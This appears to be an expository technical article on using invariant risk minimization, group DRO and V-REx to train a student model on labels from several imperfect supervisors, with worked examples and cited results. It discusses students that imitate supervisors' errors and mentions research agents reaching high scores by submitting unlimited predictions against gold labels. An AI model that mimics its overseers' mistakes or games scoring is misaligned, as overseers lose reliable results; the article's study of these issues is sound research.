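# Invariant risk minimization and group robustness across multiple weak supervisors

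## Learning from several imperfect supervisors

Invariant risk minimization and group distributionally robust optimization are methods for training a model on data from several distinct sources, such as photographs from different countries or scans from different hospitals. They aim to make the model rely on patterns that hold in every source rather than on the peculiarities of one or two. They may also help when nobody can supply enough correct labels for a task but several people or models can supply labels that are partly wrong. Each such person or model is called a weak supervisor, and the model trained on their labels is called the student.

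Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, faced this problem in biology. They wanted a model that grades reasoning step by step, on questions such as whether suppressing the gene ABCF1 in a line of liver cells affects the expression of another gene, ARCN1. Their 351,000 chains of reasoning were far too many for experts to check, so they used automatic supervisors to grade the steps. A language model judged each step under three prompts: one supplied background facts about the genes, another added worked examples, and the last supplied neither. Other models tried to complete the argument from that step, which passed if roughly half or more of their attempts reached the known final answer. None of these supervisors is reliable. For example, a faulty step can still lead to the right answer by luck. Chan and colleagues settled each label by majority vote, but they warn that a model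 trained naively on such labels may merely learn to reproduce the supervisors' errors.

A vote discards the record of which supervisor gave which label. The alternative is to treat each supervisor's labels as a separate dataset and look for a student that fits all the datasets equally well. The reasoning is that the supervisors' labels all reflect the truth but contain different mistakes, so a student that fits them equally well should have learned the truth.

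### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment that most work on the problem now follows. They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody can test that directly yet, so a small model stands in for the human. The researchers fine-tune the small model on gold labels (those known to be correct) and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a much larger model on those imperfect labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels and use its performance as the ceiling.

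Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor, as it did in nearly all of the experiments. It is possible because a large pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks. The supervisor only has to indicate which task to perform, and flawed labels may be enough for that.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, which is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, divided by the ceiling minus the supervisor's accuracy. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when trained on gold labels. If the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 points, a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the student did no better than the supervisor, and 1 means that weak labels worked as well as gold ones. The score is negative when the student does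 worse than the supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found negative scores on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption when the supervisor had to label images unlike those it had trained on.

With several supervisors, the measure requires choosing a baseline. If we add two supervisors with accuracies of 65% and 70%, the same student has closed only 2 points of a 10-point gap relative to the best of the three, a score of 0.2. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a class of linear students that three kinds of success do not imply one another: beating the combined labels that the student trained on, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on gold labels. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these it refers to.

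A high score in one setting also does not reliably carry over to another. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a score of 0.23. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions for scoring against gold labels, which real weak supervision does not allow. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

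### Truthful predictors and supervisor simulators

A student that fits the labels could be either a truthful predictor, which outputs the correct answer even where the supervisors err, or a supervisor simulator, which outputs what the supervisors would say, errors included. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contrasts a similar "human simulator" with a model that reports what it knows.

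Suppose a single supervisor labels 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The two students, the simulator and the truthful predictor, give the same answers on those 90, so they incur the same loss (the penalty that training minimizes), and more data of that kind will not separate them. They disagree on the other 10, where training favours the wrong student, because the simulator matches all 100 labels and the truthful predictor matches only 90.

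Burns and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited data, naively fitting a student to its supervisor's labels should produce perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered of zero. In practice students do better, apparently because they train on limited data and because larger models have trouble reproducing the errors of smaller ones. They also warn that this protection may not last, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make a human supervisor's errors easier to imitate than a small language model's.

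Adding supervisors changes the comparison only if they make different mistakes. A private error is a mistake that at least one supervisor makes but not all do. A shared error is a mistake that all of them make on the same inputs and in the same direction. Suppose three supervisors, A, B and C, each mislabel 10 of the 100 questions. The table shows how many labels each student fails to match when the three sets of errors do not overlap and when they coincide.

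| Student | Supervisors' errors | Misses on A | Misses on B | Misses on C | Misses on all 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful predictor | private | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Copy of A | private | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Truthful predictor | shared | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Copy of A | shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the errors are private, the truthful predictor has the better total and also the even fit, while the copy of A fits one supervisor suspiciously well. When the errors are shared, a copy of A is a copy of everyone. Its fit is perfectly even, and better than the truth's. (The example is kind to the proposal in one respect. If C were more careless than A and B, the truthful predictor would fit C worse than the others, so "equally well" needs a careful definition.)

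Real supervisors fall between these extremes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct, though people disagree on many of these items. All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, less than one item that all nine got wrong would be expected. The models were unanimous on 319 items, so they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

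The error rates that Kohli gives for each judge add up to about 2,920 wrong verdicts. Only 459 of these, about one in six, were on items that every judge missed. The rest were on items that at least one judge got right, so the earlier figures may be less bad for the proposal than they look.

Whether supervisors share an error depends on who they are. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of imaging and misreads scans from a different machine. The rest of the department will share this mistake if they all learned on the same machine as that radiologist, but not if they learned on other machines.

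### Environments and spurious cues

Ordinary training, formally called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can go wrong with a thought experiment about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A model can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the labels in the training data without determining the correct answer.

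Their remedy uses information about where the pictures came from. An environment is one source of data with its own distribution, and a predictor's risk in that environment is its expected loss there. In their example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on pasture, and 90% do in a second, where the photographer worked in another country. Suppose that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on pasture, and that many pictures are so blurred that shape identifies the animal only 75% of the time in both countries. If the two sets are of equal size, the background is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, so ERM prefers it to shape. Comparing the two sets separately shows that the background's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between countries while that of shape stays at 75%, which identifies the background as the cue to drop. Relying on shape instead lowers accuracy on the training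 data by ten points, but gives a rule that still works for pictures taken on a beach.

Pooling data from different sources destroys information about which features stay the same across them. Arjovsky and colleagues mention MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose compilers shuffled the examples so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also removed any trace of which features of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next. Low training error does not show that a model has learned the stable features. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) retells the cow example with a model that reaches zero training error by applying the background rule and memorizing the few exceptions.

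Lopez-Paz argues that we should judge a statement by whether it holds up across changes of perspective and circumstance, not by how often it occurs, because a lie that appears a million times in the training text becomes probable but is still false. This is a philosophical argument for using many supervisors. Its main weakness is that a falsehood repeated by every available source is also invariant across those sources, so the approach depends on having sources that don't all share the same error.

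One can apply the idea to several supervisors by treating each one's labelled data as an environment. If judge A favours long answers and judges B and C do not, length predicts A's labels but not theirs, so a method that looks for stable relationships should discard it. But if all the judges favour long answers, length predicts the labels in every environment, and the method treats it as stable. The analogy with photographs is also loose, because the animal pictures differ between countries but are labelled correctly everywhere, whereas supervisors may label the same inputs and differ only in the labels they give.

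### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

The established approach is to combine the labels first and train on the result. Majority vote gives each item the label that most supervisors chose. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that this implicitly assumes equally reliable supervisors whose errors are statistically independent. If their errors are independent, three supervisors with accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70% on yes-or-no questions produce a majority that is right 71.9% of the time, a little better than the best of them. The 72% student from earlier is therefore barely more accurate than a majority vote.

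Majority voting goes wrong when the more accurate supervisors are outnumbered. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers record the same facts and nobody has the true answer. Their model gives each supervisor a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each label given each true answer. Its key assumption is that the supervisors' labels are independent of one another given the true answer.

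That assumption lets us estimate supervisors' accuracy from how often they agree, without gold labels. In the simplest case, the questions are yes-or-no and each supervisor is equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no. We can define a supervisor's skill as twice its accuracy minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. If errors are independent, then twice the agreement rate of two supervisors, minus one, equals the product of their skills. The three supervisors above have skills of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the pairs agree on 53%, 54% and 56% of items, and the products are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. We can recover the first supervisor's skill from the agreement rates alone, because 0.06 times 0.08, divided by 0.12, is 0.04, the square of that skill. If the supervisor is better than chance, its skill is therefore 0.2 and its accuracy is 60%.

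Fitting the general model requires an iterative procedure, expectation-maximization. It starts from a provisional guess at the true labels, often the majority vote, and estimates each supervisor's confusion matrix as if the guess were right. It then uses those matrices to recompute the probability of each true label, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. More accurate supervisors get more weight. In the yes-or-no case, a supervisor's weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right. A supervisor with 90% accuracy has a weight of about 2.2, which outweighs two others with 60% and 65% accuracy, whose weights are about 0.4 and 0.6, even when those two agree.

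The supervisors in the bottom half of the table all make the same 10 mistakes. Because they agree on every item, the same calculation estimates their skill as 1 and their accuracy as 100%, when their true accuracy is 90%. Li and Cai express the general limit algebraically. If each supervisor's output is the truth plus an error, then adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves all the outputs unchanged. Disagreements between supervisors therefore show how their errors differ, but not the part their errors have in common.

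Errors that only partly overlap also lower the vote's accuracy. The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right on 72% of items and wrong on about 280. All nine judges were wrong on only 51 of those, so at least one judge had the right answer on the other 230 or so. Better weighting fixed few of these errors. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with gold labels available for setting the weights.

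These schemes use only the labels, whereas a student that trains on the separate environments also uses the inputs. It could learn that some feature of the input explains a group of supervisors' mistakes, which might be enough to recover the answers that a misled majority got wrong. The evidence has to show whether training across supervisors is better than pooling or voting at removing errors that only some supervisors make, and whether the errors that all supervisors share are common enough to make it fail anyway.

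## Three training objectives with supervisors as environments

A student can fit several datasets "equally well" in more than one sense. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a single final classifier to be optimal for every dataset. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst-fitted dataset. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) pushes the losses towards equality, even if some must rise. Researchers designed all three for environments such as hospitals and countries, and some of the reasoning behind them changes when the environments are supervisors.

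In what follows, Rₑ(f) is the risk of predictor f in environment e. Ordinary training (ERM) minimizes the sum of these risks.

### Invariant causal prediction

IRM descends from a statistical method for finding causes, described by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method relies on the fact that the distribution of a quantity, given all its direct causes, stays the same when an experiment disturbs any variable except the quantity itself. Predictions from other variables may change.

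Their method tests every subset of the input variables and discards those whose relationship with the target differs between environments. It returns the variables that appear in every remaining subset. If the test wrongly rejects a true relationship at most 5% of the time, the method keeps the set of true causes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it keeps that set, it returns only true causes, though it may miss some or all of them. In one gene-knockout dataset, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells. After the researchers accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they could no longer detect a difference, so the method kept the subset containing only YPL273W.

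The number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Each variable must also be meaningful on its own, which a single pixel is not. The method also assumes that no experiment directly interferes with the target.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the choice of variables with a learned representation. The model has two parts: a function Φ that turns the input into features, and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. IRM is then an optimization problem with two levels:

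minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best classifier predicts the expected label given the features. The constraint therefore holds exactly when the expected label given Φ(X) = h is the same in any two environments where the feature value h occurs. In the cow example, a representation that records only the background fails this test, and one that records only shape passes. Some useless representations can also pass, such as one that maps every picture to zero when cows are equally common in every environment, so the objective also needs the ordinary loss.

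Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression that has two inputs. X₁ is a cause of the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on its cause, X₁, gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on its effect, X₂, gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. With both inputs, the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Only the regression on X₁ alone is stable, but it fits the training data far worse, with an expected squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, compared with less than 1 for the regression on both inputs. It predicts better only when X₂ no longer follows Y. If an experimenter sets X₂ to a million, a rule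 with a coefficient of 0.95 on X₂ is wrong by about 950,000, and the causal rule is unaffected.

Invariant causal prediction fails here because it requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. IRM compares only expected values, so a change in the amount of noise does no harm.

### IRMv1

The two-level problem is hard to solve because each constraint is a training problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, simplifies it in two steps. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, give a short account of the first. Doubling the features and halving the classifier leaves the predictions unchanged, so we can fix the classifier at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. The second step replaces the constraint with a penalty. If 1 is the best multiplier for the predictions in an environment,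 then changing it slightly does not change the risk to first order, so the slope of the risk at that point is zero. IRMv1 penalizes the square of that slope:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

A more obvious penalty would be the distance between the shared classifier and each environment's best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this distance jumps at the solution we want. As Φ's weight on X₂ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier multiplies X₂ by an ever larger number to compensate.

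In the regression example, ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives coefficients of about 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. The slope is then +0.59 in the first environment, where smaller predictions would lower the risk, and −0.59 in the second, where larger predictions would. Only two linear rules have zero slope in both environments: the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero, which has twice the loss. A finite λ leaves some weight on X₂. Even with λ at 100,000, the ratio in the paper's sample code, the coefficient on X₂ is about 0.055.

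Each training step takes a batch from every environment and computes its loss with the predictions multiplied by a dummy number fixed at 1. The code splits the batch in half, finds the slope of the loss with respect to the dummy number on each half, and multiplies the two slopes to get the penalty. Squaring a single noisy slope would overestimate the penalty, because the noise would be squared as well. The code then adds up the losses and penalties and adjusts Φ by gradient descent.

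Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, solve the original problem in another way. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the average's risk in its own environment. For a wide range of classifiers, Ahuja and colleagues prove that when no change to a single classifier would reduce that risk further, the averages are the same as IRM's invariant predictors.

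### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model with parameters θ to minimize its largest risk:

minimize over θ: maxₑ Rₑ(θ)

We can also write the maximum as the largest value of Σₑ qₑRₑ(θ) over weights q that are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest risk. A low maximum therefore means low risk on any test set that is a mixture of the training groups, whatever the proportions.

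The algorithm updates the weights and the model together. It starts with equal weights, picks a group at random and computes the loss ℓ on a sample from that group. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, and η is 0.5. After sampling each group once, the algorithm has moved the weights from 1/3 each to about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every iteration, was unstable in some settings.

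Group DRO also has little left to improve when a large neural network fits every training example, because the loss is then almost zero in every group. The test dataset Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. With default settings, group DRO did better than ERM on the worst group in Waterbirds but made almost no difference on two other datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of sentence pairs.

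The remedy was strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large parameters by several orders of magnitude or stopped training early. With both ERM and group DRO tuned, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% under ERM to 91.4% under group DRO for the birds, from 47.8% to 88.9% for the faces, and from 66.4% to 77.7% for the sentence pairs. Sampling every group equally often, without the minimax objective, achieved most of the gain on images, reaching 88.0% for the birds and 83.3% for the faces. On sentence pairs, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM.

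These groups combined the true label with the spurious cue, so the researchers already knew which cue to guard against. In the regression example, where the environments differ only in σ², group DRO does not find the causal rule. Every linear rule has at least as much error in the noisier environment, so the method fits that environment, with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a group DRO solution is always a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks. In this example, every such average favours the effect.

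### V-REx and MM-REx

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, wanted protection against test environments more extreme than any mixture of the training ones. Their minimax version, MM-REx, changes one detail of group DRO by letting the weights fall below zero, down to a chosen floor qₘᵢₙ. With m environments, the objective is:

minimize over θ: max Σₑ qₑRₑ(θ), where the weights add up to 1 and each qₑ ≥ qₘᵢₙ

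The maximum equals (1 − m·qₘᵢₙ) · maxₑ Rₑ(θ) + qₘᵢₙ · Σₑ Rₑ(θ).

A floor of zero gives group DRO. With a negative floor, every environment except the worst one receives a negative weight. If the risks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the floor is −1, the weights are −1, −1 and 3, and the objective is 0.7. Lowering the first risk to 0.1 raises the objective to 0.8, so training discourages a fit that is much better in one environment than in the others.

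A version of the cow example with handwritten digits, called Colored MNIST, shows why this can make sense. The label matches the digit's shape 75% of the time everywhere. It matches the digit's colour 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. No mixture of the training environments comes close to that. But weights of 8 and −7 reproduce the test environment exactly, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so the same weights applied to the two training risks give the test risk. An MM-REx floor of −7 or lower therefore covers the test environment without a single example from it. (Weights of 10 and −9 would need the colour to match −10% of the time, so at that point the extrapolation no longer describes any possible dataset.)

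V-REx is simpler, and Krueger and colleagues found it more stable and effective:

minimize over θ: Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β · variance of the risks R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ)

At each step, training computes the average loss on a batch from every environment, adds β times the variance of those averages to their sum, and takes a gradient step on the total. This weights the gradient of each environment's risk by 1 + (2β/m) · (its risk − the mean risk). With risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and β at 30, the weights are −1, 1 and 3. Setting β to zero gives ERM, and a very large β makes equal risks the only aim.

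On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment, IRM 66.9%, MM-REx 66.1%, group DRO 22.3% and ERM 17.1%. A rule based on shape can achieve at most 75%. Some of these figures come from settings tuned on the test environment, so they show the accuracy the objectives can reach, which may be higher than a user should expect.

The labels in Colored MNIST are equally noisy in both training environments. In the regression example the noise differs between environments, so equalizing the risks selects the wrong rule. The table gives the linear rule that each objective selects.

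| Objective | Coefficient on the cause, X₁ | Coefficient on the effect, X₂ | Error when σ² = 10 | Error when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Group DRO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| V-REx, very large β | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IRM | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The only linear rule with equal risks sets its prediction equal to the effect and gives the cause no weight. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish a poor fit to an environment from noise in that environment, and they report that IRM does better when noise varies between environments. V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or colours also differed between environments.

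### From environments to supervisors

To apply these objectives to weak supervision, we let Rₑ be the student's risk on the labels of supervisor e. If the supervisors judge the same items, the environments differ only in their labels. *TPO* (2026), which concerns training language models on the preferences of different groups, treats this kind of change separately from other kinds. The probability that a group prefers one response to another varies, while the prompt and both responses stay fixed.

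This removes the causal justification for the approach. Peters and colleagues assume that nothing interferes with the target, but here the target is the only thing that changes between environments. If judge A favours long answers, length is a cause of A's labels, and a causal analysis of those labels should find it. None of the datasets contain the correct answers, which are what we want to predict. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that ERM has a good chance of success on human labels if people label almost deterministically and in the same way in every environment. When each supervisor is a separate environment, the way of labelling varies between environments.

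When supervisors are the environments, IRM requires that, among the items the student represents alike, all supervisors give the same average label. A student that relies on length violates this condition, because A approves of long answers more often than the others do. A truthful predictor can violate it too. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. Among items whose correct answer is yes, A says yes to 90% and B to 60%, so the averages differ. Extra noise was harmless in the regression example because it averaged out to zero, but errors in yes-or-no labels pull the average towards one half. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), which applied IRM to detecting toxic comments, notes that annotators' errors probably do not fall evenly on all comments, which may make the invariant relationship harder for IRM to find.

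Peters and colleagues suggest a relaxation that suits supervisors better. If something has interfered with the target in at most V environments, we only need to find a relationship that holds in all but V of them, and we don't need to know in advance which ones to leave out. With nine supervisors, two of them biased, we would look for a rule that is invariant across some set of seven. This assumes that the biased supervisors are a small minority.

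The student must not receive the supervisor's identity as an input. If it did, it could learn a separate simulator for each supervisor, fit everyone's labels, and do well on all three objectives at once. Group DRO likewise uses the group to determine which loss an example counts towards, but never gives it to the model as an input. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) instead gives the model a group-specific prompt, and proves that the best policy for the worst-off group then has the same form as the best policy under the ordinary objective. Giving each group its own answer is reasonable there because groups may legitimately want different things, but it would be self-defeating where only one answer is correct.

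### Shared items and separate items

When every supervisor labels the same items, group DRO amounts to a weighted vote. For squared error and cross-entropy, training on a weighted sum of the supervisors' losses has the same effect as training on the weighted average of their labels. Suppose A labels an item yes and B and C label it no. With equal weights, the student's target is a one-third probability of yes. If A's weight rises to 0.6, the target becomes 0.6, making yes the more likely label. Group DRO gives more weight to the supervisors whose labels the student fits worst, who may be the most careless, whereas the Dawid-Skene model favors those it estimates to be accurate. V-REx and MM-REx can also give a supervisor a negative weight, which counts that supervisor's vote in reverse.

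The IRMv1 penalty is zero only when the slopes for A and B are both zero. For both kinds of loss, this requires the student's score, multiplied by the difference between A's label and B's, to average to zero over the items. (The score is the prediction itself for squared error and the log-odds of yes for cross-entropy.) A student that leans towards yes wherever A says yes and B says no is therefore penalized. Items on which A and B agree, including those that both get wrong, contribute nothing to this average.

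If supervisors label separate items, the way items are assigned can undermine the objectives. Suppose A labels only medical questions and B only legal ones. A student can then use the topic, almost as well as the supervisor's identity, to copy A on medicine and B on law, and no objective will detect it. V-REx can also penalize a truthful predictor when the items differ in difficulty. If A and B are equally skilled but A's questions are harder, A's labels will contain more errors, so a truthful predictor will have a higher risk on A's labels than on B's.

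*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with ordinary environments, such as hospitals with different proportions of smokers. When some cases are harder than others and the mix of cases differs between environments, V-REx can select the wrong features even with unlimited data. IRM finds the right predictor with unlimited data but performs poorly on limited data. The paper reweights the examples until the mix of relevant features is comparable across environments. When the environments are supervisors, whoever assigns the work can avoid most of the problem by distributing the items at random.

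Random assignment does not stop a large student from memorizing. When supervisors label separate items, no two labels conflict, so the student can fit them all. The largest risk and the variance of the risks then approach zero whatever the student has learned. Yoshida and Slavakis prove, under a smoothness assumption, that the IRMv1 penalty does too, because it is at most a constant times the total training loss. When supervisors label the same items, a student without access to their identities cannot fit two conflicting labels, so the loss stays above zero and the objectives can affect training. But a large enough student can memorize how the supervisors voted on each item, so regularization is still needed.

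## When invariance across supervisors picks out the truth

Even when the supervisors label the same items and the student cannot memorize them, we still need a reason to think that a relationship that holds for every supervisor is the true one. Lopez-Paz gives a general answer, taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Invariances* (2001), Nozick defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, meaning changes of viewpoint that ought to make no difference. An object's length is not objective in this sense, because observers moving at different speeds measure different lengths, but they all agree on the space-time interval, which combines distance and time. Nozick thought invariance explains the more familiar marks of objectivity: people can reach a fact from different angles, they can agree on it, and it holds whatever they believe or want.

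Lopez-Paz gives the example of a training text that keeps repeating that the capital of France is Berlin. A person who finds this claim in one very large source, but contradicted by the radio, encyclopedias and teachers, will dismiss it. Asking for a second medical opinion is the same kind of test.

Neither answer in this example is invariant, since the largest source still gives Berlin. The person is taking a majority vote in which each source counts once, however often it repeats its answer. IRM, which Lopez-Paz presents as the formal version of the idea, instead requires that once we know the relevant features of an item, knowing who labelled it should not help us predict the label any better. Supervisors may disagree on many items, as long as those features have the same relationship to everyone's labels. This is why the method can sometimes recover an answer that most supervisors got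 wrong.

### Which sources count

Nozick's definition requires a list of admissible transformations, which he held nobody can know in advance. Scientists revise this list and their list of facts together, each in light of the other. Lopez-Paz also cites the philosopher Federica Russo, who finds no "golden recipe" for choosing environments in the social sciences. In weak supervision, the corresponding choice is whose labels the student must account for. If we add a supervisor who answers at random, no informative relationship holds across all supervisors, while adding a near copy of an existing supervisor tests nothing new.

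One could also try to create the sources. Lopez-Paz sketches a procedure in which a language model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each of them (as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist, say) and keeps what the answers have in common, or abstains if they have nothing in common. Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can expose an answer that depends on the framing of the question, but not an error repeated throughout the model's training corpus. Finding such an error requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The same limit applies to a panel of supervisors made from one model with several prompts, such as the three that Chan and colleagues used to grade biological reasoning.

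Lopez-Paz also acknowledges that evidence that IRM outperforms ordinary training has been limited, and suggests this is partly because a label alone provides only a few bits of information.

### Ten judges and one cue

A small example shows how invariance can recover the truth when nearly all the supervisors have the same bias. Ten judges mark answers as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Half of the answers are right, half are long, and length is independent of correctness. Each judge gives the true label with probability 0.4. Otherwise, nine of the judges mark long answers right and short ones wrong, and the tenth does the opposite. Judging by length in either direction gives the correct label half the time, so every judge labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the answers correctly.

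Let T be the true label and C the cue, which is +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The average label from each of the nine judges is 0.4T + 0.6C, and the tenth judge's is 0.4T − 0.6C. The average over all ten is 0.4T + 0.48C.

| Answer | Average label, each of the nine | Average label, tenth judge | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and long | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.88 |
| Right and short | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.08 |
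| Wrong and long | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.08 |
| Wrong and short | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.88 |

Under squared loss, ERM learns the pooled average, whose sign always matches the cue. The student is correct on only half of the answers, fewer than any judge it learned from.

Combining the labels first doesn't help. With ties split evenly, a majority vote is right on about 70% of the answers, no better than a single judge, and a student trained on the votes learns the cue again. The Dawid-Skene model does worse. Any two of the nine agree on 76% of the answers, and each of them agrees with the tenth judge on 40%. If the judges' errors were independent, these rates would mean the nine are 86% accurate and the tenth 36%. The model would therefore count the tenth judge's votes in reverse.

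To see what the other objectives do, let the student predict aT + bC. Its risk on the labels of a given judge is

R = 0.48 + (a − 0.4)² + (b − c)²

where c is 0.6 for each of the nine and −0.6 for the tenth.

IRM looks for features on which every judge has the same average label. Suppose the representation records only T. Half of the right answers are long, so the effect of length cancels out and every judge's average label for them is 0.4. For wrong answers it is −0.4. The classifier 0.4T is therefore optimal for all ten judges. A representation that records only length fails, because long answers average +0.6 from the nine and −0.6 from the tenth, and one that records both features fails too. (A representation that records only whether T and C match does pass, as does a constant, but every judge's average label is then zero and the risk is 1 instead of 0.84.)

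IRMv1 reaches the same result through the slope of the risk, which is 2(a² + b² − 0.4a − cb). The slope is zero for both values of c only if b is zero. Then a must be 0.4 or 0, and the ordinary loss is lower at 0.4.

For V-REx, the tenth judge's risk is 2.4b higher than the others', so the risks are equal only when b is zero. A moderate penalty is enough, because the student answers every question correctly once the cue's weight falls below the truth's weight of 0.4, which happens when β exceeds about 3.9.

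Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two risks. A positive b raises the tenth judge's risk above 0.84 and a negative b raises the risk on the other nine, so the best b is again zero. At that solution, the tenth judge has as much weight as the other nine together. Giving the tenth judge any weight between one-sixth and one-half would also have produced a student that is always right.

| Student | Weight on the truth | Weight on the cue | Risk, each of the nine | Risk, tenth judge | Correct answers |
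|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the nine | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 50% |
| ERM | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.65 | 50% |
| IRM, group DRO, and V-REx with very large β | 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 100% |

### What the recovery depends on

The student in this example already represents the true feature, and training only has to select it. Burns and colleagues expect something similar of large pretrained models. Arjovsky and colleagues' main theorem on linear models similarly requires that some linear map recover the stable feature from the input. If the student could represent only length, all three objectives would discard length and leave a constant prediction.

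The judges must also differ in how much they rely on the cue. For IRM and V-REx, a difference in degree is enough. Suppose the tenth judge also favours long answers, but a little less strongly, with c at 0.5. A strong enough penalty still removes the cue, but V-REx now needs a β of about 1,300, and with limited data the difference would be easy to miss. Group DRO needs a judge with the opposite bias. With c at 0.6 for nine judges and 0.5 for the tenth, it fits the tenth judge and predicts 0.4T + 0.5C, which still relies on the cue. If the tenth judge behaves exactly like the other nine, none of the objectives removes the cue. Two kinds of judge provide one comparison, which can expose one cue, and exposing several cues requires more kinds of judge.

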